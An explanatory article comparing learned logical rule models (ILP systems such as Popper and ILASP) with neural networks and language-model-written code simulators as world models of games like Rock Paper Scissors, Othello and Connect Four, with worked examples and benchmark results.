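# Learned Rule Models and Explained Neural Networks as World Models of Games

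## What is being compared?

Games such as chess, Othello and Rock Paper Scissors have exact rules, and two kinds of computer program can learn much about those rules from records of play. A rule learner turns the records into explicit rules, or into an ordinary program, that a person can read. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, and it learns to predict the next move. Whatever it has learned about the rules is spread across those weights, where nobody can read it directly, so researchers need separate tools to explain the network afterwards.

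### Traces and world models

Both families start from game traces. A game trace records the players' moves and, in some datasets, the state of the game after each move, such as the position of the pieces or the score. In *Inductive general game playing*, Cropper, Evans and Law (2019) built a dataset of traces from 50 games. Their software generated 1,000 traces per game. Each trace began at the game's initial state, and every player picked a random legal move at each step until the game ended or reached 100 steps. They acknowledge that they chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily. Too few traces would leave some of the rules unexercised, but if the traces covered every state, a learner could memorise them.

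A program's world model is what it learns from the traces. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. For a game, this means whatever the program has learned about which states exist, which moves are legal and what each move does.

People use the term "world model" loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, report heated conversations in which it was unclear what anyone was arguing about. Their definition roughly requires that a simple function can recover the state of the world, or some simplified image of it, from the network's internal activity. They leave the effects of actions for later work. They also refuse to infer a world model from accuracy alone. For example, a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards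 by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. It would never be wrong, but it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a behavioural definition instead. Under this definition, a model has recovered the world if the sequences it can generate are exactly the valid ones, so a complete table of legal continuations would pass. The two definitions disagree about the table because they serve different purposes. Someone who only wants correct tic-tac-toe predictions can use the table. A table for chess would be too large to store, so a network that predicts well on unfamiliar chess games must be using some other method, and it then matters which method it uses.

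### Two ways to write down the true rules

A specification is an exact formal statement of a game's rules, used as the ground truth for judging a learned model. The specifications used with rule learners come mostly from general game playing, research in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and must then play it. Every game of this kind can be represented as a graph in which each state is a point and each move is an arrow to the next state. Genesereth points out in *General Game Playing* (2024) that the graph for chess has more than 10^30 states, too many to write out, but that logical rules can describe the same graph in three or four pages.

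Such rules are written in the Game Description Language (GDL), which describes a state as a set of facts and the game's mechanics as rules for deriving new facts. Both are built from predicates, which are named relations. A few predicates have a fixed meaning in every game.

| Relation | Meaning | In Rock Paper Scissors |
|---|---|---|
| role(r) | r is a player | p1 and p2 are players |
| init(f) | fact f holds at the start | the step is 0 and both scores are 0 |
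| true(f) | f holds in the current state | p1 has 0 points |
| does(r, a) | player r makes move a | p1 throws stone |
| legal(r, a) | r may make move a now | p1 may throw stone, paper or scissors |
| next(f) | f will hold in the next state | the step will be 1 |
| goal(r, n) | r has reward n in this state | the reward follows from the score |
| terminal | the game is over | the last round has ended |

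A typical rule is `next(step(N)) :- true(step(M)), succ(M,N)`. Here `:-` means "if", capital letters stand for any value, and `succ(M,N)` means N comes directly after M. So if the game is at step M, the next step is the number after M.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) explain in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* that GDL treats any fact the rules do not derive as false. The simulator also discards the old state after every move, so the rules must derive even unchanged facts again. In Rock Paper Scissors, one rule has to carry a player's score over after a draw and another after a loss, though a rulebook for people would not need to state either. According to *Repairing General Game Descriptions* (2025), `legal`, `goal` and `terminal` may not depend on `does`, so the state alone determines whether a throw is legal, before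 anyone has moved.

The second form of specification is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite set of states with exactly one next state for each state and move. It is defined as W = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F), where Q is the set of states, Σ is the set of symbols (the moves, in a game), q₀ is the starting state, and F is the set of accepting states. The transition function δ takes a state and a move and returns the next state. Vafa and colleagues add a reject state, which every illegal move leads to and no move leaves. Every other state is accepting, and a sequence of moves is valid if it never reaches the reject state.

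Rock Paper Scissors over three rounds has 20 states. A state consists of the step and the two scores, so there is one state before the first round, three after it, six after the second and ten after the third. The two players' throws combine in nine ways, so 90 arrows leave the ten states in which play continues. The GDL reference solution for the same game has 12 rules.

The two forms are closely related. *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery* (2014) describes GDL as a way of defining an automaton with one state for each state of the game. But an automaton can also encode less than the full rules. In Rock Paper Scissors, every throw is legal in every round, so an automaton that only separates legal sequences from illegal ones can ignore the scores and count the rounds. It needs only four states plus the reject state. Anyone who checks a model against an automaton has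 to know whether it encodes the full rules, because a check against the smaller automaton cannot reveal a mistake about the score.

### One round, recorded twice

The two families receive the first round of such a game in different forms. At step 0, with both scores at 0, player p1 throws stone and p2 throws paper. Paper beats stone, so p2 gains a point and the step becomes 1. Cropper and colleagues use this transition to illustrate their learning task. The middle column below follows their notation, which writes GDL's true(score(p1,0)) as true_score(p1,0). The last column shows what a network trained only on moves would receive.

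| Part of the event | Facts for a rule learner | Tokens for a network |
|---|---|---|
| State before | true_step(0), true_score(p1,0), true_score(p2,0) | none |
| Moves | does(p1,stone), does(p2,paper) | stone/paper |
| State after | next_step(1), next_score(p1,0), next_score(p2,1) | none |
| False alternatives | next_step(2), next_score(p2,0) and seven more | none |
| Background | beats(paper,stone), succ(0,1) and similar facts | none |

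The three facts about the state after the move are positive examples, and the nine false alternatives are negative ones. In inductive logic programming (ILP), the main approach to learning rules of this kind, the program searches for general rules that entail the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The facts here state which throw beats which but don't define winning a round, so the learner has to construct that concept itself.

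A token is one item from a fixed vocabulary, much like a word. If each pair of throws had its own token, a Rock Paper Scissors network would have a vocabulary of nine, and a whole game would be a string of three tokens, such as stone/paper, paper/paper, scissors/stone. The best-known network of this type is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on Othello games in *Emergent World Representations*. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Training begins with random weights. The network takes in the opening moves of a game and assigns each of the 60 squares a probability of being the next move, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the move that was played more probable. The input does not include the board, the colour of the discs or the rule for flipping them, and the network has to learn even that square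 C4 lies below B4.

Whether this kind of training requires a world model depends on the game. If two players throw at random, each of the nine pairs of throws has a probability of one ninth in every round, whatever the score. A network could therefore predict the next pair as well as possible by always giving those nine equal probabilities, without tracking the score. In Othello, the legal squares depend on which discs earlier moves have flipped, so good prediction requires tracking the board or something that stands in for it.

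The table also shows that a comparison between the families is uneven. The rule learner receives the states, the background facts and a list of what did not happen, while the network receives moves. Researchers chose this setup and can choose a different one. For example, *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains sequence models directly to track the chess position, with the correct position as the training target. When a rule learner needs fewer games than a network, part of the reason may be that each game gives it more information.

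### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

A learned set of GDL rules makes the predictions itself, so a person can see why it predicts a point for p2 by following the rules from the throws to the score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls such models inherently interpretable and says that they provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes.

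A trained network has to be explained separately, after training, with tools that are not part of it. This is called a post-hoc explanation. One such tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as the board, from the network's internal activity. Because the explanation is separate from the network, it can be inaccurate. An explanation is faithful if it describes the information the network uses to make its predictions, but a tool may decode a property that the network doesn't use. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models because post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful.

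The distinction between the two families is less clear than these definitions suggest. In Cropper and colleagues' dataset of 50 games, each game has between 2 and 101 reference rules, and one game needs 451 separate conditions and conclusions. A person who can read any one of those rules may still not understand what they do together. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) warns that many modern models claimed to have built-in explainability later turned out not to give faithful explanations. This warning applies less to logical rules, because the computer runs the same text that a person reads.

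### Marking a model against the rules

Researchers use games for this work because they know the true rules exactly. Every sequence of chess moves leads to exactly one position, and researchers can check a predicted state with a GDL simulator. Cropper and colleagues also note that because each game comes with a complete set of rules, they know the learning problem has a solution, and the length of those rules gives some indication of how hard it is.

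In most of science, nobody has a specification of the phenomenon to check a model against. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) shows why that matters. Suppose a scientist has a network that predicts some phenomenon accurately and a faithful explanation of the network. Accuracy measures how well the predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network. Even if both are perfect, the network may still work differently from the phenomenon. For a game, we can compare the network with the specification, but this only partly settles the question, because a specification fixes the states, the legal moves and their results, and two programs can agree on all of these while computing them differently.

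The two families can be compared on accuracy, amount of data, and auditability. Accuracy is usually measured differently for each. Rule models are tested on how often they predict the outcome of a move correctly, or on whether they predict every case correctly. Networks are usually tested on how often their most probable next move is legal, which is easier to achieve without tracking the state of the game. The amount of data depends on both the number of games and what each game's record contains. Auditability is how much a person can establish about a model by examining it, beyond what its test scores show.

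For all three, we can also ask whether a specification can reveal that a learned model is wrong when its predictions look good. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In a game, a shortcut is a regularity that gives correct predictions on the training games without depending on the true state or rules. Suppose that in every recorded round with a throw of paper, the other player happened to throw stone. The rule "whoever throws paper gains a point" would then fit all of those rounds and any test rounds from the same collection, but it would fail when paper meets scissors.

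Either family could pick up this shortcut. If a rule learner did, the faulty rule would be written out, and checking it against the nine possible pairs of throws would expose it. A network would have no written rule to check, so an examiner would have to find moves that trigger the error. A larger game has far more move sequences than anyone can try, but the search can still succeed. For most of the chess networks in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), at least one method of choosing adversarial moves exposed errors in close to 100% of attempts.

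## How does a rule learner recover a game's rules from traces?

A rule learner generates candidate rules and compares what they derive with what happened in the recorded games. Testing one rule is easy, but finding the correct rules is hard because a few records fit many rules, most of them wrong. The correct rules may also be long and may depend on concepts that appear nowhere in the records.

### The learning problem

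In inductive logic programming, the learner receives background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. For a game, B contains the current state, the players' moves and fixed facts such as which throw beats which. The learner has to find a hypothesis H, which is a set of rules, that meets two conditions:

- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

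Here B ∪ H is the background and the rules together, ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail". *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) calls the first condition completeness and the second consistency. H must also belong to a hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses the learner may consider. Whoever sets up the task limits this space by choosing which predicates may appear in a rule and, often, how many variables and conditions a rule may have.

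Cropper and colleagues call the task of learning a game's rules from traces inductive general game playing (IGGP). Their software makes a set of examples for each of `legal`, `goal` and `terminal` from every recorded state, and a set for `next` from every pair of consecutive states. A single hypothesis must satisfy all the sets for its relation, so a rule that fails on one transition in a thousand is not a solution.

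Records of play list only true facts, so the software has to generate the negative examples. It lists every fact that the game's vocabulary can express and treats any that the record leaves out as false. If a player may move only up or down, "left is legal" and "right is legal" become negative examples. This works because the simulator records every legal move, including those that nobody chose. Someone watching the games would see only the chosen moves and could not be sure that the others were illegal.

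### The step counter by hand

The smallest useful example is the step counter of Rock Paper Scissors. At the start, the background includes `true_step(0)` and the facts `succ(0,1)`, `succ(1,2)` and `succ(2,3)`. The positive example is `next_step(1)`, and the negative examples are `next_step(0)`, `next_step(2)` and `next_step(3)`.

Suppose the learner first tries `next_step(N) :- succ(M,N)`. Any number that follows another number satisfies this rule, so the rule derives 1, 2 and 3. It is complete but too general. Adding the condition `true_step(M)` gives the correct rule, which derives only 1 because M must now be the current step, 0.

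But `next_step(N) :- succ(0,N)` also derives only 1, which fits the single transition. It has one condition fewer than the correct rule, so a learner that prefers short rules would choose it. A second transition refutes it, because at step 1 the rule still derives 1 when the correct answer is 2.

Other shortcuts take more transitions to rule out. In the first round p2 wins a point, so p2's score equals the step number both before and after that round. A rule that computes the next step number by adding one to p2's score therefore predicts the first two transitions correctly. If the second round is a draw, the score falls behind the step number, and the rule gets the third transition wrong.

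| Candidate rule | Step 0 (correct: 1) | Step 1 (correct: 2) | Step 2, after a draw (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `next_step(N) :- succ(M,N)` | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| `next_step(N) :- succ(0,N)` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `next_step(N) :- succ(M,N), true_score(p2,M)` | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `next_step(N) :- succ(M,N), true_step(M)` | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last two rules have the same length, so a preference for short rules cannot separate them. Only a game in which p2 fails to win a round can do that. Varied traces protect a rule learner from such shortcuts.

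The score is harder to learn than the step because its reference rules rely on the helper relations `wins`, `loses` and `draws`, which the learner does not receive. People also make mistakes with these rules. The GDL original gives the winner the next higher score, but the Prolog translation printed by Cropper and colleagues reverses the two arguments of `succ`, so a winner with one point would drop to zero. *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (Flynn, 2020) repeats the error.

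### Aleph, Metagol and ILASP

A rule learner can try every hypothesis only on the smallest tasks. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) gives an example with eight relations, in which a rule may have at most four variables and four literals (a literal is a single condition or conclusion). At least 3,183,545 rules are possible, and a hypothesis can be any set of them, so there are at least 2^3,183,545 hypotheses. ILP systems differ mainly in how they avoid searching most of such a space.

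Aleph starts from one positive example and builds the most specific clause that entails it, which includes every condition that held in that example. For the first transition of the step counter, this clause would be roughly that the next step is N if N follows M, the current step is M, p1's score is M, p2's score is M, p1 throws stone and p2 throws paper. Aleph then searches for a subset of these conditions that scores well on all the examples. It adds the best rule to its hypothesis, sets aside the examples that the rule covers, and starts again from one of the remaining examples. The correct rule and the shortcut that uses p2's score are both subsets of this clause, so Aleph too needs later transitions to tell them apart.

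Metagol uses templates called metarules, which fix the shape of a rule and leave the predicates open. The *chain* metarule has the form P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B). If A labels one recorded transition, substituting `next_step` for P, `true_step` for Q and `succ` for R gives the correct rule for the step counter. Metagol finds such substitutions by trying to prove the positive examples and saving the substitutions that the proof needs. If no known predicate fits, it can add a new one and learn its definition. This is called predicate invention, and it could let a learner form a concept such as winning a round without being given it.

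Templates can greatly reduce the search. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), which is not about games, compares ILP systems inside a larger program. With Metagol, the search usually finished within 10 seconds, while ILASP could not finish within the five-minute limit. However, a learner with templates can never find a rule whose form matches none of them.

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) uses a general-purpose solver to search for rules. Answer set programming expresses a search problem as logical rules, and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. ILASP encodes the learning task in this form, including every example and every candidate rule, and the solver is guaranteed to find the shortest hypothesis in the space that fits the examples. But the solver must first write out every instance of every candidate rule, and this step alone can use up the available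 time when the hypothesis space is large.

For the IGGP games, Cropper and colleagues built a version of ILASP called ILASP\*. It starts with a few examples, finds the shortest hypothesis that fits them, and looks for an example that this hypothesis gets wrong, just as the second transition refuted `succ(0,N)`. It then adds that example and searches again. ILASP\* also leaves out rules that entail a negative example, rules that explain none of the current positive examples, and rules that a shorter rule can replace. To make the search feasible, its developers limited rules to five conditions and switched off predicate invention.

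ILASP\* learned the step counter and the score of Rock Paper Scissors perfectly. Its rule for the winner, tidied up, is `next_score(P,N) :- true_score(P,M), succ(M,N), does(P,A), does(Q,B), beats(A,B)`. The rule writes out the conditions for winning a round instead of defining a predicate for it. For draws, ILASP\* learned a separate rule for each player, because the setup gave it no way to require that P and Q be different players, and without that requirement every player would draw with themselves. The result is correct but longer than necessary, and a reader has to work out why one idea has two rules. Metagol can invent predicates, but it did not solve this task.

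### Learning from failed hypotheses

Popper, which Cropper and Morel introduced in 2021, builds candidate hypotheses one at a time and uses each failure to rule out others, a method called learning from failures. The method relies on the fact that, with logical rules of this kind, a hypothesis can only gain conclusions when a rule is added and can only lose them when a condition is added to one of its rules.

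In the step counter example, the candidate `next_step(N) :- succ(M,N)` derives the false conclusions 2 and 3. Any hypothesis that adds rules to this one will derive them too, so Popper discards all those hypotheses without testing them. Another candidate, `next_step(N) :- true_step(N)`, makes the next step equal to the current one. It does not derive the positive example, and adding conditions cannot make it do so. Popper can therefore discard every rule that has `true_step(N)` as a condition.

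Popper turns these lessons into constraints for the solver that proposes the next candidate. Popper considers hypotheses in order of size, smallest first. Newer versions also keep any hypothesis that entails at least one positive example and no negative ones, then look for the smallest combination of these hypotheses that covers all the positive examples. For the Rock Paper Scissors score, one rule might cover the wins, another the losses and another the draws.

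Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025) explain in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* that systems that list all possible rules in advance cannot learn rules with many literals, because the list would be too long. Popper avoids this problem by never building the list, though it still has to search the same space of rules.

### Fifty games, thirty minutes per relation

Researchers had taught programs the rules of particular games long before the 2019 IGGP study. Cropper and colleagues mention Bain's 1994 thesis on the legality of moves in the king-and-rook-against-king chess endgame. In 2012, Björnsson's system learned the dynamics of simplified board games as finite automata, and Kaiser's learned the legal moves and winning conditions of five board games from videos, though not how a move changes the state. Much of this research gave the programs helpful concepts in advance.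 For example, a program that learned when a Sudoku board is valid started with definitions of "same row" and "same column".

In the IGGP study, the learners received only the low-level relations in each game's own description, together with their types. Each of the 50 games provided four tasks, one each for `legal`, `next`, `goal` and `terminal`, for 200 in total. Each system had 30 minutes to learn each target relation. The players in the traces moved at random, though Flynn later varied this.

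The study compared four ILP systems (Aleph, Metagol, ILASP\* and ASPAL) with simple methods that learn no general rules. ASPAL encodes its task much as ILASP does but without the reductions that ILASP\* makes. The best of the simple methods was nearest neighbours. For a new state, it finds the five training states that differ from it in the fewest facts, then predicts each fact that was a positive example in at least half of them.

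The first measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive test examples that the model derives and the share of negative ones that it does not.

balanced accuracy = ½ × (true positives / all positives + true negatives / all negatives)

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most examples are negative. In the first transition of the step counter, a model that never derived anything would be right about three facts out of four, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The second measure was the share of tasks that a method solved with no errors on the test examples.

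| Method | Balanced accuracy | Tasks perfectly solved | Next-state tasks perfectly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every fact | 48% | 4% | 0% |
| Assume that nothing changes | 56% | 4% | 0% |
| Predict what is usually true | 64% | 15% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 5) | 80% | 19% | 0% |
| ASPAL | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| Aleph | 66% | 18% | 4% |
| Metagol | 69% | 34% | 6% |
| ILASP\* | 86% | 40% | 18% |

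Even the 40% slightly overstates how well ILASP\* does, because in 4% of the tasks neither the training data nor the test data contains a positive example, so an empty set of rules gets a perfect score. Without those tasks, ILASP\*'s share would be roughly 38%.

The next-state column matters most for a world model, because `next` describes what each move does. ILASP\* solved this relation for nine of the 50 games, all of them small for this dataset, with at most 27 reference rules each. By contrast, ILASP\* and Metagol each solved 52% of the `terminal` tasks, some of which only require checking whether a counter has reached its limit.

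These figures are a poor basis for ranking ILP systems. The study ran Aleph with its default settings, gave Metagol the same templates for every game and capped the length of ILASP\*'s rules. It advises readers to largely ignore the systems' relative performance. Comparing the rule learners with simple methods is more informative, but the two measures give conflicting results.

### Why the two measures disagree

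Nearest neighbours has a higher balanced accuracy than Metagol (80% to 69%), but Metagol solves 34% of the tasks perfectly and nearest neighbours only 19%. This is partly because nearest neighbours always produces an answer, which is usually close in a familiar position, while Metagol returns a program only if the program explains all the training examples. If a simple rule covers 99% of them and the remaining 1% require a complicated rule that Metagol cannot find, it returns nothing and scores 50%. Its balanced accuracy rose to 76% when it learned from a sample of the examples instead. ILASP\* returns its latest hypothesis when time runs out, which helps to explain its high score.

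The other part of the reason is that a move in these games usually changes little of the board, so a model can predict most facts about the next state by copying the current one. On the next-state task for Sudoku, copying has a balanced accuracy of 99%, against 86% for ILASP\*, even though copying never adds a digit to the board and so can't be used to play the game. For checkers, copying scores 91%, nearest neighbours 90% and ILASP\* 95%, but none of them gives the correct rules.

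Nearest neighbours also can't generalise to a fact that never appears as a positive example in the training traces. If a piece arrives on squares a and b in those traces but never on c, nearest neighbours can't predict an arrival on c. A rule with a variable for the square can, because it covers all three squares.

Small errors also grow over a game, because each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. Suppose a model derives the whole next state correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of getting through 100 moves without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A program that plans by simulating many moves ahead would often be planning in a position that can't arise. The perfect score is therefore the more relevant measure for a world model, but a hypothesis that lacks only one rare rule gets no credit under it, even though a person might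 easily add the missing rule.

### Where the search breaks down

The ILP systems failed mostly by running out of time, and seldom by finishing with a wrong answer. ASPAL timed out on most tasks. Aleph did produce hypotheses, but when Cropper and colleagues read them, they found that Aleph had mostly memorised facts about specific examples and learned few general rules.

One cause is that the correct rules are long. The dataset's reference definition of `goal` for Connect Four uses 14 rules with 72 literals in total. The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with the number of rules, and Metagol has difficulty learning programs with more than eight rules.

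The reference solution needs only those 72 literals because it defines a line in terms of rows, columns and diagonals, and then defines the goal in terms of lines. Without these intermediate concepts, the same definition takes more than 400 literals. ILASP\* could not invent predicates, so it would have needed a long definition of this kind, in rules of at most five conditions. Metagol could invent predicates, but each new one enlarges the search. Its templates also limited what it could learn. According to the study, no established method was known for choosing templates for relations with many arguments, and Metagol could not learn relations such as the one that gives the row, column and content of a Sudoku cell.

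A wide choice of background relations has a similar effect. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) reports that learning a whole task at once would make Popper's search space grow rapidly. Its method learns an ordered list of smaller targets, such as what counts as a tower, and adds each learned definition to the background for the next target. The same approach might work for Connect Four if the learner learned lines first and then the goal. But the list of targets would then supply the concepts that the IGGP study withheld, so the result would show less about what a learner can find in the traces alone.

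A few failures came from the data. In the training traces for the `terminal` task of Untwisty Corridor, the game never reaches a terminal state, so ILASP\* learned that the game never ends. The test data contained a counterexample, but a better search would not have helped because the learned rule fit all the training data.

### What newer systems have changed

In recent work, Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo shrink Popper's search by removing rules that differ from another rule only in the names of their variables. If a rule is wrong with the variables M and N, it is also wrong with K and N, so Popper need not test both. In 2019, no method scored above 50% on the `terminal` task of Sokoban. With this change, the time spent generating hypotheses for that task fell from 1,075 seconds to 59.

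Shrinker, the system that Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna built, examines the background knowledge before learning begins and removes rules that can't belong to an optimal hypothesis. In Rock Paper Scissors, it finds that no two numbers can each be the successor of the other, so a rule with both `succ(M,N)` and `succ(N,M)` among its conditions can never apply. It also finds redundant conditions. If A is 0 and B follows A, a rule doesn't need to require that B is 1. Ten seconds of this preparation cut Popper's learning time for the Rock Paper Scissors score from 353 seconds to 51. For Duikoshi's rule for whose turn comes next, the time fell from about six and a half hours to one second.

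Rule learners can now learn some games in full. Popper with Shrinker finished all six relations of Horseshoe in less than six minutes altogether. In 2019, ILASP\* had reached a balanced accuracy of 90% on Horseshoe's next-state task and 77% on its `terminal` task. In other games, the hardest part, the relation that describes how a move changes the board, remains unsolved. For the board game Kono, Popper with Shrinker learned the step counter in two seconds, the turn in 32 and the score in 260, but had not finished this relation after an hour. The corresponding searches for Alquerque, Breakthrough, checkers and Connect Four also reached the one-hour limit.

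A search that reaches the time limit may already have found good rules, because Popper returns the best hypothesis it has. When a search finishes, no better hypothesis exists in the permitted space, but the one it found may still predict new games poorly. In tests of Shrinker, Popper without Shrinker learned a rule for Tiger vs Dogs that gives one player a score of 0 whenever a particular mark occupies the square (3,3). Its accuracy was 58%.

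The newer Popper experiments also treat each part of the next state, such as the board or the step counter, as a separate task, and the step counter is nearly always easy. The 2019 results treated the whole next state as one task per game, so a perfect score for Kono required getting the board, the turn, the score and the step counter all right. The Popper results therefore cannot be converted into a percentage comparable with the 40% of 2019. The 2019 figures no longer reflect what rule learners can do with small and medium-sized relations, but learning how moves change a large board is still slow or unfinished in many games, as those figures would suggest.

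In November 2026, Benterki and colleagues reported the highest recent score: Popper and three versions of their own system, in which a language model proposes the hypotheses, each solved all 30 tasks in their comparison. Only nine of the tasks came from the IGGP games. All 30 came from Popper's own benchmark suite, which the team acknowledges partly explains the perfect scores. A task counted as solved if the rules fitted the examples supplied. One task outside IGGP, on program analysis, had no negative examples. Popper's rules for it counted as a success even though they relied on coincidences in the background facts and would fail on larger programs.

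## Can a language model write the rules as a program?

Popper's search for rules describing how a move changes the Connect Four board had not finished after an hour. In 2025, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct Python simulator of the whole game in about two calls. Such a program is called a code world model. The two results are hard to compare because the language model also received the game's rules in English and had probably seen Connect Four programs during training.

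### From a rules text to a tested program

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) give a language model a description of a game and five traces of random play. Each trace lists the states, the legal moves, the rewards and what each player could see. The model must write Python functions with fixed names. Most of these functions have a counterpart in GDL.

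| Function | What it returns | Nearest GDL relation |
|---|---|---|
| `apply_action` | the state after a move | next |
| `get_legal_actions` | the moves allowed now | legal |
| `get_rewards` | each player's reward | goal |
| `get_current_player` | whose turn it is, or a code for "game over" | terminal |
| `get_observations` | what each player can see | none |

The software then turns every recorded transition into unit tests, small automatic checks that pass or fail. In Connect Four, the move `x3` drops player x's disc into the fourth column, because columns are numbered from zero. The tests run the program on the recorded state with this move and compare the new board, the legal moves and the rewards with the trace. If a draft numbers the rows from the top but the trace numbers them from the bottom, the disc lands in the wrong row, the test fails, and the error message shows both boards.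 The next prompt contains the faulty program, the failed test and this message, with an instruction to write corrected versions.

Lehrach and colleagues mostly organise the repairs as a tree search, though the simplest way would be one long conversation that continues until every test passes. The search keeps all the drafts and links each one to the draft it came from. It chooses which draft to repair next by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a random number for each draft and picking the draft with the highest. The number tends to be higher for drafts that pass more tests and for drafts that the model has seldom tried to repair. The search can therefore go back to another draft if several repairs to the best one fail. It stops when a draft passes every test or after 500 attempts. The share of tests that a program passes is its transition accuracy.

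Unlike Popper, the tree search cannot rule anything out for certain. Each new draft is only a better-informed guess, so a correct program may still exist after 500 failed attempts.

### Ten games, five traces each

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games. They invented four of these for the study so that no programs for them would be on the internet. One of the four, tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board with four in a row to win, is still close to familiar games. The others are a chess-like game on a 5×5 board, a card game called Hand of War, and Quadranto, in which two players hunt each other on a small grid and see only which quarter the opponent is in. The test set had 10,000 transitions from 100 further games. Each player in those games either moved at random or used a planner that knew the true rules, so the test included positions from skilled play.

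Both players see everything in five of the games. The study reports correct models for all five. The programs for four made no errors on the test set, while the backgammon programs failed about 7 tests in 10,000. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four took two calls to the language model on average, the chess-like game took about five, and backgammon took about 17.

The other five games hide some information from the players. A poker planner, for example, has to consider which cards the opponent might hold. The language model therefore also writes a function that takes what one player has seen and done and generates a complete history consistent with it, including the hidden cards. The tests replay this history through the program and check that the player would have seen the same things. Passing shows that the history is possible, but not how likely it is.

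| Game | Transition accuracy, training | Transition accuracy, test | Hidden-history accuracy, training | Hidden-history accuracy, test | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of War | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

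The programs reached perfect training accuracy on four of the games, but on three of these they got some transitions wrong in new playthroughs. Five random playthroughs leave many situations untested, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence that the rules are right.

The language model used all 500 attempts at gin rummy without producing a program that passed its tests. The paper's text gives the transition accuracy as 84% in training and 79% on the test set, which differs from the figures above, taken from the paper's table. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the multi-stage scoring caused the failure. A player who ends the round lays out sets and runs of cards, the opponent may add cards to them, and the points then depend on what each player has left over. A program has to perform all these steps correctly and in order.

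The traces behind this table reveal every player's hidden information after the fact. In a harder version of the experiment, the traces contained only what one player could see. The tests could then check only whether the made-up histories reproduced that player's observations, not the transitions between true states. On new games, this accuracy fell from 100% to 67% for Bargaining and from 54% to 10% for gin rummy.

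### Playing with the learned rules

Lehrach and colleagues tested whether the programs were good enough to play with by using them in Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that simulates many continuations of the game before each move. This planner played against the same kind of planner with the true rules and against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly. If a learned program is correct, the two planners should win about equally often. The planner with the learned program played 100 games going first and 100 going second against each opponent.

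| Game | Wins against the true rules (first / second) | Wins against Gemini 2.5 Pro (first / second) | Gemini's forfeits (first / second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 8 / 7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Connect Four | 69 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0 / 0 (all draws) | 5 / 0 (the rest draws) | 0 / 0 |
| 6×6 tic-tac-toe | 88 / 37 | 89 / 93 | 0 / 0 |
| 5×5 chess | 18 / 49 | 100 / 100 | 92 / 97 |

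The paper describes the two planners as similarly good in all five games, but the one using the learned program lost more than 90% of its backgammon games, so passing almost every test does not guarantee good play. The description is fair for Connect Four, where whoever goes first has the advantage. In 6×6 tic-tac-toe, the planner with the learned program also had a function for estimating how promising a position is, and its opponent did not, so its wins there are not evidence of better rules.

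The results against Gemini depend heavily on forfeits. A player forfeits by attempting an illegal move, and the arena did not show Gemini which moves were legal. Every backgammon win and nearly every 5×5 chess win came by forfeit. These wins show that Gemini could not reliably name a legal move in the required format, which a correct program can always do, but they show little about strategy. The Connect Four and 6×6 tic-tac-toe results are better evidence that planning with a program beats asking the same language model for moves.

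By the study's count, its method beat or matched Gemini in nine of ten games, all except Hand of War. Gin rummy is among the nine even though its program was badly wrong, because Gemini forfeited almost every game. The gin rummy program itself forfeited 94% of its games against the planner with the true rules.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) replicated the Connect Four result with programs that passed every test. The planner beat the language model 29 games to 1. The study's experiments cost about $2 in total in calls to language models.

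### What the rules text contributes

The description of Connect Four gives the size of the grid, how discs fall, what counts as a win or a draw, and how to write down a move. A rule learner would have to discover from the traces that a line of four wins, but the language model only has to translate that rule into code. The traces supply details the description leaves out, such as how the recorded states store the board, and reveal where the model has misread the description.

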